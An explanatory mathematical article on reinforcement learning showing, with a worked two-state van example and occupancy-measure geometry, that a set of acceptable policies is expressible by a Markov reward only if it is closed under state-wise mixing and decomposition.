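# Which reinforcement learning tasks stay closed under mixing of optimal policies, and so can be written as a reward function

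## What is a task specification, and what does it mean to mix policies?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error how to act. At each step it observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. A designer chooses the rule that produces this number, and the learning algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, a chess program receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and a robot in a maze receives −1 for every step it spends inside.

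A reward function that depends only on the current state and action cannot express everything a designer might want. One reason is that when two policies both collect the most reward possible, so does any mixture of them. If a designer approves of both policies but disapproves of some mixture of them, no such reward function can express what the designer wants. Applying this fact takes care, because "task", "express" and "mixture" each have more than one meaning in the literature.

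### Where the question came from

The underlying assumption, which Sutton stated in 2004 and called the *reward hypothesis*, is that any goal or purpose can usefully be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward, that the agent receives. The hypothesis is informal and does not specify what counts as a goal or what the reward may depend on.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, made the reward hypothesis precise enough to test. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward he gets. Alice has to decide what the task is and, separately, find a signal that conveys it to Bob. On their account, reward solves only the second problem. One can therefore write the task down in some other form and check whether any reward function matches it. They found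 tasks for which none does. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions on a designer's preferences under which the hypothesis holds.

A task specification states which behaviour counts as good, without mentioning reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function and the task it expresses to a sentence and its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers can mean the same thing if they lead to the same preferences among behaviours.

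### Environment, policy and value

An environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a distribution over starting states. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters for the future.

A small environment is enough for most of what follows. A van shuttles between a depot and a shop along either of two roads of equal length. The environment has two states, "at the depot" and "at the shop", which the van visits alternately, starting at the depot. Each state has two actions, road 1 and road 2.

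A policy is a rule for choosing actions from the current state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy may randomise. The van has four deterministic policies, written here in the notation Abel and colleagues use for their two-state examples. Policy 12 means taking road 1 from the depot and road 2 from the shop. Under policies 12 and 21, the van drives round a loop, in opposite directions. Under policies 11 and 22, it goes out and back by the same road.

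A Markov reward function R assigns one number to each pair of state and action, regardless of earlier history. (It may also depend on the state that comes next. Averaging over the possible next states turns such a reward into one for state and action alone, with the same expected totals.) The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t. The return is the weighted sum of all the rewards along one run,

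R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

and the value of a policy is its expected return.

Suppose the van's owner pays 3 for leaving the depot by road 1, 3 for leaving the shop by road 2, and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = ½. (Practitioners usually set γ at 0.9 or higher, but ½ keeps the fractions short.) Policy 12 earns 3 at every step, so its value is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6. Policy 11 earns 3 only at the depot, on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so its value is 3 + 0.75 + 0.1875 + … = 4. Policy 22 earns 3 only at the shop, on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so its value is 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.09375 + … = 2. Policy 21 earns nothing, so its value is 0.

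The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Under policy 12, taking road 1 from the depot gives 3 now plus half of the 6 that the van earns from the shop onwards, so Q = 6. Road 2 gives 0 now plus the same half of 6, so Q = 3. Comparing the action values in a state shows whether changing the action there would increase the return.

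A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from the start. In the van example, 12 is the only optimal policy. Sutton and Barto's chapter uses a stricter definition, which requires an optimal policy to be at least as good as every other policy from every state. At least one such policy always exists in a finite environment. The two definitions differ only over states that the policy never reaches. The van reaches both of its states under every policy, so the definitions agree here.

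### Value as a dot product

One more quantity makes the effect of mixing much easier to see. The occupancy measure ρ of a policy records, for each state and action, the discounted expected number of times that the policy takes that action in that state:

ρ(s,a) = Σₜ γ^t · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

To get from here to value, take the expected return, Σₜ γ^t · E[R(sₜ,aₜ)], and write out each expectation as a sum over states and actions of the probability times the reward. Then change the order of the two sums, which is legitimate because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The reward R(s,a) does not depend on t, so it comes out of the sum over time, and what remains beside it is ρ(s,a):

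value of a policy = Σ R(s,a) · ρ(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

If R and ρ are lists of numbers, this is their dot product. Abel and colleagues use it to turn the search for a suitable reward function into a set of linear constraints.

The van's discounted number of visits is 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 to the depot and half that, 2/3, to the shop. Each deterministic policy assigns all of a state's discounted visits to one road.

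| Policy | Depot, road 1 | Depot, road 2 | Shop, road 1 | Shop, road 2 | Value at the rewards above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 4 |
| 12 | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 6 |
| 21 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |

The occupancy measure depends on the environment, the discount factor and the policy, but not on the reward function. A policy affects its value under a Markov reward function only through this measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every such reward function, even if they behave differently in individual runs.

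### Three meanings of "a reward expresses a task"

The weakest meaning is that the reward makes one chosen policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this is always possible for a deterministic policy, and they call this form of the problem "rather trivial". The reward can be 0 for the action that the policy prescribes in each state and −1 for any other action. If the chosen policy is 21, it has value 0, while 22 has −2/3, 11 has −4/3 and 12 has −2. The chosen policy is then the only optimal one, except for policies that differ from it only in states the agent never visits, because no reward can separate their values from the start.

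A stronger meaning is that the reward makes the policies in a given set optimal and all others worse. Abel and colleagues call this kind of task a set of acceptable policies. They require the set to be non-empty and its policies to be deterministic, though one can ask the same question with stochastic policies included. For the van, "Drive round the loop, in either direction" is such a task, with policies 12 and 21 acceptable and 11 and 22 not.

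Abel and colleagues also consider a looser condition, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Take the task "use road 1 at least once per round trip", for which the acceptable policies are 11, 12 and 21. A reward of 1 for road 1 and 0 for road 2 gives these policies the values 2, 4/3 and 2/3, and gives 22 the value 0. This reward meets the looser condition but not the exact one, because only 11 is optimal. Abel and Ho's recent restatement gives the looser condition, while the 2021 paper treats the exact one as canonical. The mixing argument applies to the exact condition because it concerns optimal policies.

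The most demanding kind of task is a policy ordering, where the reward must reproduce a whole ranking of policies. Abel and colleagues motivate it with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish walking into the fire from standing still at the start, a difference the designer surely cares about. Skalse and Abate prefer orderings because the algorithm will rarely find an optimal policy in a complex environment, so what the designer gets depends on how the imperfect policies are ranked. Their orderings also cover stochastic policies.

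To reproduce an ordering, a reward function must rank every policy correctly, not just make the best ones optimal. With the rewards in the table, the van's policies rank 12, 11, 22, 21 from best to worst. If the owner cuts the payment at the depot from 3 to 1, policy 12 stays on top with value 10/3, but 22 (value 2) overtakes 11 (value 4/3). The two reward functions have the same optimal policy but rank the others differently. So if no reward function can make exactly the top policies of an ordering optimal, none can reproduce the ordering, but one that does make them optimal may still rank the rest incorrectly.

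### Three ways to mix policies

Suppose the owner is happy with both 12 and 21. What would it mean for the van to mix them?

An agent could follow a recombination, a deterministic policy that in each state copies the action of one of the given policies. Copying 12 at the depot and 21 at the shop gives the policy 11, and copying them the other way round gives 22. Neither 11 nor 22 ever completes the loop, although each of their actions comes from a policy that always does.

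Under state-wise randomisation, the van picks at random between the given policies' actions in each state, and it picks afresh on every visit. With a fair coin, half of its round trips are loops on average. The probabilities may differ from state to state, and a recombination is the extreme case in which they are all 0 or 1.

In a coin-toss mixture, the van tosses once, before it first leaves the depot, and follows the chosen policy from then on. It always drives the loop, in a direction set by the toss. Bowling and colleagues write such a mixture as pA + (1 − p)B, where A and B are probability distributions over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and p is the chance of drawing the history from A. A coin-toss mixture is not a policy in the sense defined above, because the van's choice at the shop depends on a toss that is not part of the current state. The mixture's value is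 the average of its components' values, weighted by their probabilities.

The chance that the first round trip is a loop is therefore 0 for the recombination 11, one half for the fair state-wise randomisation and 1 for the coin-toss mixture. These are three observably different behaviours, but they have only two distinct occupancies. The state-wise randomisation and the fair coin-toss mixture both put 2/3 on each road at the depot and 1/3 on each road at the shop, so every Markov reward function gives them equal value (3, at the rewards in the table), even though the mixture drives a loop every time and the state-wise randomisation only half the time.

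That coincidence depends on the road the van takes not affecting where it goes next. Suppose an agent can stay in a room or leave it for good, with γ = ½. "Always stay" gives a discounted total of 2 steps in the room and "leave at once" gives 1, so tossing a fair coin once to choose between them gives an expected total of 1.5. An agent that tosses a fresh coin at every step is still in the room at step t with probability (½)^t, so its expected total is 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3. A reward of 1 per step in the room would therefore give the two mixtures different expected returns.

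The optimal set of a task or a reward function contains all the policies it ranks best. Closure means that mixtures of optimal policies are also optimal, for a specified kind of mixture. Decomposition means that if a policy that randomises is optimal, so is every policy that uses only the actions it uses. The mixing test checks a task's optimal set for both properties. The loop task fails closure under recombination because it accepts 12 and 21 but rejects 11, though the task's owner might still be content with a coin-toss mixture, which never leaves the loop. A task that accepted only a van choosing its road at random on every trip would fail decomposition, because it would reject all four deterministic policies whose actions the van uses.

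## Why do mixtures of optimal policies stay optimal under a reward function?

Under a Markov reward function, each state has a set of best actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses only from those sets. If two policies are optimal, any policy that copies or randomises among their actions state by state also chooses only best actions, so it is optimal too.

Skalse and Abate prove this in an appendix. They also prove the converse, that any choice of one non-empty list of actions per state gives the optimal set of some reward function. So a set of policies is the optimal set of some Markov reward function if and only if, for some choice of lists, it contains exactly the policies, deterministic or stochastic, that use only listed actions.

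Their two-sentence proof leaves one condition unstated. To avoid that condition at first, we call a policy "optimal" if it has the highest possible value from every state, not only from the start, as in Sutton and Barto's chapter.

### Every reward function produces lists

Fix a reward function R, and let V∗(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. In a finite environment at least one policy achieves V∗(s) from all states at once. Let Q∗(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following such a policy afterwards:

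Q∗(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · V∗(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Two optimal policies may take different actions, but both have the value V∗(s) from every state s, so they have the same action values Q∗. No action value Q∗(s,a) can exceed V∗(s), since taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards would otherwise beat the best possible value. The best actions in s are those for which Q∗(s,a) equals V∗(s).

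An optimal policy takes only the best actions in each state. Its value from s is the average of Q∗(s,a) over the actions it takes there, weighted by their probabilities. This average equals V∗(s), and no Q∗(s,a) is larger than V∗(s), so every action with positive probability must have Q∗(s,a) = V∗(s).

A policy that uses only best actions is also optimal. Suppose its value in some state were below V∗. Its first action is a best action, so the shortfall in that state is γ times the average shortfall in the next one. If D is the largest shortfall in any state, then D ≤ γD, and because γ is below 1, D must be 0. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the same equivalence as part of what he calls the fundamental theorem of the subject. He adds that it is improper to speak of "the" optimal policy, since any choice among the best actions is optimal, even one that varies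 with the history.

Suppose the van's owner pays 3 for leaving the depot by road 1 and nothing otherwise, with γ = ½ as before. The best values are 4 from the depot and 2 from the shop. At the depot, road 1 has Q∗ = 3 + ½ · 2 = 4 and road 2 has Q∗ = 0 + ½ · 2 = 1. At the shop, both roads have Q∗ = ½ · 4 = 2. The depot's list therefore contains only road 1, and the shop's list contains both roads. The optimal policies are 11, 12 and every policy that takes road 1 from the depot and picks at random at the shop.

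The loop task accepts only policies 12 and 21. If both are optimal, roads 1 and 2 are both on the depot's list, because each policy uses one of them there. The same is true of the shop's list. Policies 11 and 22 then also use only listed roads, so any reward function that makes the two loops optimal makes 11 and 22 optimal too.

The argument needs both policies to be optimal, not just equally good. Ortner's *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves a counterpart of the result for long-run average reward and gives an example of two tied policies whose recombination has a different value. The same can happen with the van. If the owner pays 1 for road 1 from the depot and 2 for road 1 from the shop, policies 12 and 21 both have the value 4/3, but their recombinations 11 and 22 have the values 8/3 and 0.

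### Every choice of lists comes from some reward function

Conversely, given the lists, we can construct a reward function whose optimal policies are exactly those that keep to them. It gives 0 for a listed action and −1 for any other, extending the reward function that made a single chosen policy optimal. A policy that keeps to the lists collects 0 from every state, and no policy can do better because no reward is positive. A policy that takes unlisted actions with probability p > 0 in some state has a value of at most −p from that state, so it is not optimal.

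This reward function depends on neither the transition probabilities nor the discount factor, which is unusual. For a typical reward function, the lists change with the discount factor. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how the discount factor's range, from 0 to 1, splits into finitely many intervals, with the optimal set constant on each. The environment usually matters too. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them, and they conclude that their designer, Alice, must know exactly which environment the agent will be in. She does not need to know this if her task is an exact set of acceptable policies and every state counts. If the set has lists, the same rewards of 0 and −1 work in every environment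 with those states and actions, and if it has none, no reward function works in any of them.

The construction shows that the condition on lists is sufficient as well as necessary. It is of little use for designing rewards, since anyone who can write down the lists already knows which actions to take.

### Splitting the condition into closure and decomposition

The mixing test checks for closure and decomposition without using lists. For sets that may contain stochastic policies, these two properties together are equivalent to the list condition, provided that closure means closure under state-wise randomisation.

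A set built from lists clearly has both properties. Conversely, suppose a non-empty set has both. We put an action on a state's list if at least one policy in the set uses it there, and for each listed action we pick one such policy. We then form a new policy that, in every state, chooses among the picked policies with equal probability and acts as the chosen one would. By closure, this policy belongs to the set. It uses every listed action in every state, so by decomposition the set also contains every policy that keeps to the lists. No policy in the set uses an unlisted action, by the definition of the lists.

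Neither closure under state-wise randomisation nor decomposition is enough alone. A task that accepts only a van tossing a fair coin at each stop is closed, because mixing a policy with itself changes nothing, but it fails decomposition. A task that accepts the four deterministic policies and no stochastic ones satisfies decomposition, because a deterministic policy uses one action per state and no other policy uses only those actions. This second task is also closed under recombination, but not under state-wise randomisation. No reward function can express it, because if both roads are optimal, choosing between them at random is optimal too.

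If the task concerns only deterministic policies, as in Abel and colleagues' sets of acceptable policies, closure under recombination is the only condition to check, because decomposition then holds automatically. Closure is sufficient because any deterministic policy that keeps to the lists, formed as before, takes the same action in each state as some policy in the set. It is therefore a recombination of members of the set and belongs to it. Checking recombinations of two policies at a time is enough, because repeating the operation produces recombinations of any number of policies.

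### The same result as geometry

Occupancy measures give a second view of the result, in which coin-toss mixtures also find their place. The numbers ρ(s,a) cannot be arbitrary, because an agent can only leave a state as often as it has started in it or arrived there. With discounting, this gives one equation for each state s:

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = Pr(the run starts in s) + γ · Σ P(s|s′,a′) · ρ(s′,a′),

where the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Grand-Clément shows that every list of non-negative numbers satisfying these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. To recover a policy, divide ρ(s,a) by the total for the state s. The result is the probability of taking action a there. (If the total is 0, the policy never visits s and any action will do.)

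The set of occupancy measures is bounded and defined by a finite number of linear equations and inequalities, so it is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

The van's polytope can be drawn as a rectangle 4/3 wide and 2/3 high. Its equations fix the discounted visits at 4/3 for the depot and 2/3 for the shop, so the only two free numbers are how much of each total goes to road 1. The corners are the four deterministic policies, with 11 diagonally opposite 22 and 12 diagonally opposite 21.

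Value is the dot product of R and ρ, so a reward function is a linear function on the polytope. On the van's rectangle, points of equal value lie on parallel straight lines. If one slides such a line towards higher values, the last points it touches are the optimal ones, and they form a corner or a whole side. If the reward function gives all policies the same value, the whole rectangle is optimal. The corners, the sides and the whole rectangle are the rectangle's faces. In general, a face of a polytope is the set of points where some linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) uses this definition. Optimal sets are therefore the same as faces when policies are described by their occupancy measures.

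The lists reappear when one asks how much a policy loses by taking actions that are not the best. The loss from taking action a in state s once is V∗(s) − Q∗(s,a). If one multiplies these losses by ρ(s,a) and adds them up, the equations above cancel every V∗ term except those for the starting states. What remains is

best value from the start − value of the policy = Σ ρ(s,a) · [V∗(s) − Q∗(s,a)].

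We can check this with the van's rewards in the first table, which are 3 for road 1 from the depot and 3 for road 2 from the shop. The best value is 6 from both states, and each wrong road has Q∗ = 3, so taking it loses 3. Policy 11 takes the wrong road only at the shop, where its discounted number of visits is 2/3. It therefore loses 3 × 2/3 = 2 in total and has value 4, which matches the table.

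Every term in the sum is at least 0, so a policy achieves the best value from the start exactly when ρ(s,a) = 0 for every action a that is not among the best in state s. Each of these conditions restricts the policy to one face of the polytope. In the van's rectangle, "never take road 2 from the depot" restricts it to one side, and adding "never take road 1 from the shop" leaves only the corner 12.

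### Where coin-toss mixtures fit

A coin-toss mixture of two policies has an occupancy measure on the straight segment between theirs, and the coin's bias determines where. For the loop task, the possible mixtures fill the diagonal from 12 to 21. This diagonal is convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points, so it is closed under coin-toss mixing. But it is not a face, because its midpoint is also the occupancy measure of a van that tosses a fresh fair coin at every stop and so uses both roads in both states. By decomposition, any reward function that makes the midpoint optimal also makes all four corners optimal.

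For this rectangle, the result can also be proved by addition. The occupancy measures of policies 12 and 21 have the same sum as those of 11 and 22, so the two pairs have the same total value under any Markov reward function. If 12 and 21 both reach the maximum value, 11 and 22 must too, because neither can exceed the maximum to offset a shortfall in the other.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, use a definition of a face that matches the mixing test closely. A face is a convex part of the set such that, if a genuine mixture of two points lies in it, both points do. The first half is closure under coin-toss mixing and the second is the corresponding form of decomposition. They also describe the smallest face that contains a given occupancy measure. In a finite environment, it consists of all occupancy measures that are 0 wherever the given one is 0.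 (Their models have runs that end and no discounting, but a discount factor of ½ has the same effect as a chance of ½ that the run ends after each step.)

The smallest face containing a mixture of two policies can be larger than the segment between them. In the van example, the centre of the rectangle is a mixture of policies 12 and 21, but the smallest face that contains it is the entire two-dimensional rectangle. This is a counterexample to a theorem by Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, which states that a mixture of p + 1 deterministic policies lies in a face of dimension at most p, and so would put the centre in a face of dimension at most 1.

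Randomising separately in each state can give the same segment of occupancy measures as a single toss between two policies, but the same probability can give a different point on it. According to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021), this happens when the two policies differ in only one state. For the agent that can stay in a room or leave it for good, a single fair toss gives the point halfway from "leave at once" to "always stay", while a fresh fair toss at every step gives a point only a third of the way along. To match the single toss, the agent has to stay with probability 2/3 at each step, because the single toss gives an expected total of 1 for staying, out of 1.5 for being in the room. Both kinds of mixture remain on the segment, so if its two ends are optimal, both mixtures are too.

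No corner is a mixture of other points. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, uses this property to show that several reward functions with thresholds can separate sets that a single one cannot.

### States that a policy never reaches

So far, we have required an optimal policy to maximize value from every state. Skalse and Abate use a weaker definition, which counts only the value from the starting distribution. Their proposition is not quite true under that definition.

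Grand-Clément gives an environment that shows the problem. From the start, "left" leads to state A and "right" to state B. In A, "left" leads to a goal and "right" to a dead end. In B, the two actions are reversed. Once the agent enters the goal or the dead end, it stays there forever. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and nothing elsewhere. With γ = ½, the values are as follows.

| Action at start, A, B | Route | Value from start | Value from A | Value from B |
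|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left, left | start, A, goal | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| right, right, right | start, B, goal | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| left, right, right | start, A, dead end | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| left, left, right | start, A, goal | ½ | 1 | 1 |

"Always left" and "always right" both achieve the best possible value from the start, though each would act badly in a state it never visits. The policy in the third row combines the two, following "always left" at the start and "always right" in A, and it ends in the dead end. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at each state, it reaches the goal half the time and has the value ¼. Only the coin-toss mixture keeps the value ½, because the agent picks one policy at the start and follows it to the end.

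The proof fails because it assumes that both policies share one table of action values. Under "always left", going right at the start and then following the policy is worth 0, because the agent would go left in B. Under "always right", the same first step is worth ½. The two policies have the same value from the start but different values from A and from B.

The converse also fails. Let every list contain only "left", with rewards of 0 and −1 as before. "Always left" has value 0 from the start state, but so does "left, left, right", which breaks the rule only in B, a state it never reaches. Abel and colleagues, who also judge policies from the start state, give a two-state example of this kind. Miura excludes such tasks by requiring that no acceptable policy share its occupancy measure with an unacceptable one.

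There are two ways to repair the statement. One is to require optimality from every state, as in the proof above. The other is to keep the weaker definition and apply the lists only where the policy goes:

Suppose each state has a non-empty list of allowed actions. The policies that use only allowed actions in every state they reach are exactly the policies with the best value from the start under some Markov reward function. Conversely, for any Markov reward function, there are lists of this kind for which the policies with the best value from the start are exactly those that use only allowed actions in every state they reach.

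One direction follows from the formula for the total loss, because ρ(s,a) is 0 in any state the policy does not reach. The other direction follows from the reward of 0 and −1. In the example, the start's list contains both actions, A's list contains "left" and B's contains "right". "Always left" satisfies the condition because it never reaches B.

With this version, closure under recombination requires the recombined policy to copy, in each state it reaches, a policy that also reaches that state. Decomposition needs no such restriction, because a policy that uses only another policy's actions reaches only states that the other policy reaches. If the other policy keeps to the lists in every state it reaches, the first policy does too. Closure under coin-toss mixing still holds, because the value of the mixture is the average of two equal values.

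The geometric argument also still holds, because it doesn't depend on states that a policy never reaches. The occupancy measures of the policies with the best value from the start still form a face, which is convex. But Grand-Clément's example shows that the policies themselves, as tables of action probabilities, need not form a convex set. This is possible because averaging two tables mixes the policies' actions separately at each state, while averaging two occupancy measures corresponds to tossing a coin once at the start to choose which policy to follow.

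The two versions coincide when every policy reaches every state, as in the van example, or when a run has a positive probability of starting in any state. Li and colleagues assume the second condition, which they describe as common in reinforcement learning. If the agent might start in B, a policy that goes left there is no longer optimal.

### How many sets pass?

When every state matters, this result lets us count the sets of deterministic policies that some reward function can pick out. With two actions, each state has three possible non-empty lists of actions: road 1, road 2 or both. Two states give 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, each producing a different set of policies. The van's four deterministic policies form 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty sets, so reward functions can pick out 9 of the 15. These are the faces of the rectangle: four corners, four sides and the whole. The other six are the two diagonals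 and the four sets of three policies.

Abel and colleagues' experiments use four states and three actions by default, which gives 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. Each state has 7 possible nonempty lists of optimal actions, so 7⁴ = 2,401 sets of policies are closed under mixing, out of 2⁸¹ − 1 (about 2.4 × 10²⁴) nonempty sets.

| Policies in the set | Sets that pass: two states, two actions | Sets that pass: four states, three actions |
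|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 81 of 81 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 324 of 3,240 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 108 of 85,320 |
| 4 | 1 of 1 | 486 of 1,663,740 |
| Any number | 9 of 15 | 2,401 of 2⁸¹ − 1 |

Two policies pass as a set only if they differ in exactly one state, because recombining policies that differ in two or more states produces a third policy. Each of the 81 policies differs in one state from 8 others (four states, with two alternative actions in each), so 81 × 8 / 2 = 324 pairs pass, or one in ten. The number of policies in any passing set is the product of the lengths of its lists. With three actions, each length is 1, 2 or 3, so a set of five policies can never pass.

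These fractions treat every set as equally likely, but designers do not pick tasks at random. An instruction given state by state, such as "take either road from the depot, but come back by road 2", is already a choice of lists and always passes. The instruction to drive a loop makes the right road home depend on the road out, so no choice of lists can express it.

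## Which sets of acceptable behaviour can no reward function pick out?

The loop task comes from Abel and colleagues, who state it for an abstract environment with two states and two actions and use it to prove their main theorem. According to the theorem, for each of three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task of that kind that no Markov reward function can express there. The three kinds are sets of acceptable policies, policy orderings, and trajectory orderings, which rank individual runs.

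To specify a trajectory ordering, a designer fixes a number of steps N and ranks the possible runs of that length from the start state. A reward function expresses the ranking if ordering the runs by total discounted reward gives the same result. The paper's example is an instruction to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or else just a subgoal in under twenty. Policy and trajectory orderings can both be partial, meaning the designer can leave some policies or runs unranked.

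### One identity, two impossible tasks

With discount factor γ, the van makes D = 1/(1 − γ²) discounted visits to the depot and S = γ/(1 − γ²) to the shop, whichever roads it takes. The value of the policy that takes road i from the depot and road j from the shop is therefore

V(ij) = D · R(depot, i) + S · R(shop, j).

If we add the values of policies 11 and 22, each of the four rewards appears once. The same happens with 12 and 21, so

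V(11) + V(22) = V(12) + V(21)

for every Markov reward function.

This is the equality that ruled out the loop task, which Abel and colleagues describe as using each action in exactly one state.

No reward function can express the task "use road 1 at least once per round trip", which accepts every policy except 22. If 11, 12 and 21 all have the value v, the identity gives 22 the value v as well. A reward function can rule out 22 only by making road 2 a mistake at the depot or at the shop. If it is a mistake at the depot, 21 is no longer optimal, and if it is a mistake at the shop, 12 is no longer optimal.

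The loop task also proves the theorem for orderings. A policy ordering that ranks 12 and 21 equal, and both above 11 and 22, restates the same task. A trajectory ordering can rank the two-step runs "out by road 1, back by road 2" and "out by road 2, back by road 1" above the two runs that use the same road twice. The returns of the two good runs, R(depot, 1) + γR(shop, 2) and R(depot, 2) + γR(shop, 1), have the same sum as those of the two bad runs, so the good runs cannot both have higher returns than both bad ones.

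Reward functions also can't produce most strict rankings of the van's four policies. The best policy must take the road with the higher reward in each state and the worst must take the road with the lower reward, so the two have no action in common. Any of the four policies can be the best, and that choice determines the worst, but the other two can come in either order. Reward functions can therefore produce 8 of the 24 strict rankings. This fits Abel and colleagues' informal explanation that a reward function is unlikely to put two policies at opposite ends of a ranking if they behave almost identically.

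### Moving in one direction, and going round

Another example in the paper is a robot on a grid, whose state is its pair of coordinates, with the task "always move in the same direction". The four acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down". Suppose the robot may start in any cell. If a reward function makes all four policies optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell. Every policy is therefore optimal, including those that send the robot in circles.

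The example is weaker if the robot always starts in the same cell and its moves never fail. "Always left" then visits only the start and the cells to its left, and "always up" only the start and the cells above it, so no two acceptable policies share a cell other than the start. We can give a reward of 0 for any move from the start, 0 for continuing straight away from it, and −1 for every other move. A deterministic policy then has value 0 exactly when the robot keeps to one direction. The set of four policies is still inexpressible under the paper's definitions, but only because they tie with other policies that differ from them only in cells the robot never visits.

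A summary that Abel and colleagues published in December 2021 gives an example without this weakness. The robot starts in a corner and must go all the way round the grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Both policies visit every cell on the circuit and take opposite actions in each. On a three-by-three grid with the centre blocked, the circuit has eight cells. If both policies are optimal, so are all 2⁸ = 256 policies that choose clockwise or anticlockwise separately in each cell. Only two of these complete the circuit. Under any other, the robot eventually reaches a cell where the policy reverses its direction, and then shuttles between two neighbouring cells. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which its coordinates do not show.

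Bowling and colleagues call failures that concern unvisited states "steady state" failures, and failures like the loop task "entailment" failures. In a steady-state failure, the designer prefers one policy to another although both produce the same distribution over histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption. Entailment failures violate an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference, which requires that adding the same first step before two continuations multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. The first step can therefore weaken the preference but cannot reverse it. For the van's owner, the first step does reverse the preference, because the owner prefers to return by road 2 after going out by road 1, and by road 1 after going out by road 2.

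### Letting acceptable policies differ in value

Under Abel and colleagues' looser criterion, which doesn't require acceptable policies to tie, a reward function can pick out "anything except 22" but still not the loop task. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same reward as before, 1 for road 1 and 0 for road 2, D is 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26 and S is 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74, which gives the following values.

| Policy | Value | "Anything except 22" | "Each road in exactly one state" |
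|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | acceptable | unacceptable |
| 12 | 5.26 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 21 | 4.74 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 22 | 0 | unacceptable | unacceptable |

Any threshold between 0 and 4.74 separates 22 from the other three, but no threshold accepts the two loops and rejects 11, because 11 has a higher value than both. No other reward function can give both 12 and 21 higher values than 11 and 22, because the values of 12 and 21 would then have a larger sum than those of 11 and 22, which the identity rules out.

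Tasks with a budget often resemble "anything except 22". *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of slides about the paper, gives the example of reaching a goal in fewer than ten steps in expectation. If an agent has time for either of two detours but not both, any combination is acceptable except taking both. A reward of −1 per step, with a discount factor close enough to 1, gives every policy that meets the deadline a higher value than every policy that misses it.

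Under the looser criterion, the reward function contains a preference the designer does not have. The van's owner considers 11, 12 and 21 equally good, but an agent that maximises the reward in the table will always drive 11. This does no harm if the owner only wants to avoid 22, but it matters if the owner later adds a second reward, say for fuel, to break the tie among the other three policies, because the fuel reward would first have to outweigh gaps of about 5 that don't reflect anything the owner wants.

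For the looser criterion, Miura shows that a reward function with a threshold can separate the good policies from the bad ones if and only if two shapes do not meet. One shape consists of the good policies' occupancy measures and all the points between them, and the other is formed the same way from the bad policies. On the van's rectangle, a straight line can separate any corner or side from the remaining corners, but it cannot separate one diagonal pair from the other because the diagonals cross. The looser criterion therefore admits 13 of the 15 non-empty sets, compared with 9 under the exact criterion. The additional sets are the four that contain three policies, and the two diagonal pairs still fail.

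### Which environments have an inexpressible set?

The identity V(11) + V(22) = V(12) + V(21) holds only because the van's choice of road does not affect where it goes next. But Abel and colleagues state that no reward function can express the loop task, whatever the transition probabilities or discount factor. A more general argument confirms this under both criteria.

The proof uses a standard result called policy improvement. If a policy is not optimal from every state, one can change its action in a single state so that its value rises there and falls nowhere else. Take an environment where the agent has a choice of actions in at least two states, and let the acceptable policies be two that differ in exactly two states. Suppose some reward function gives both a higher value from the start than every other policy. If one of them were not optimal from every state, changing its action in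 one state would produce a policy at least as good from the start. The new policy could not be the other acceptable one, which is two changes away, so it would be unacceptable, and this contradicts the assumption that every unacceptable policy has a lower value. Both acceptable policies must therefore be optimal from every state. But then a policy that follows one of them in the first of the two states and the other in the second is also optimal, even though it is unacceptable, so no such reward function exists.

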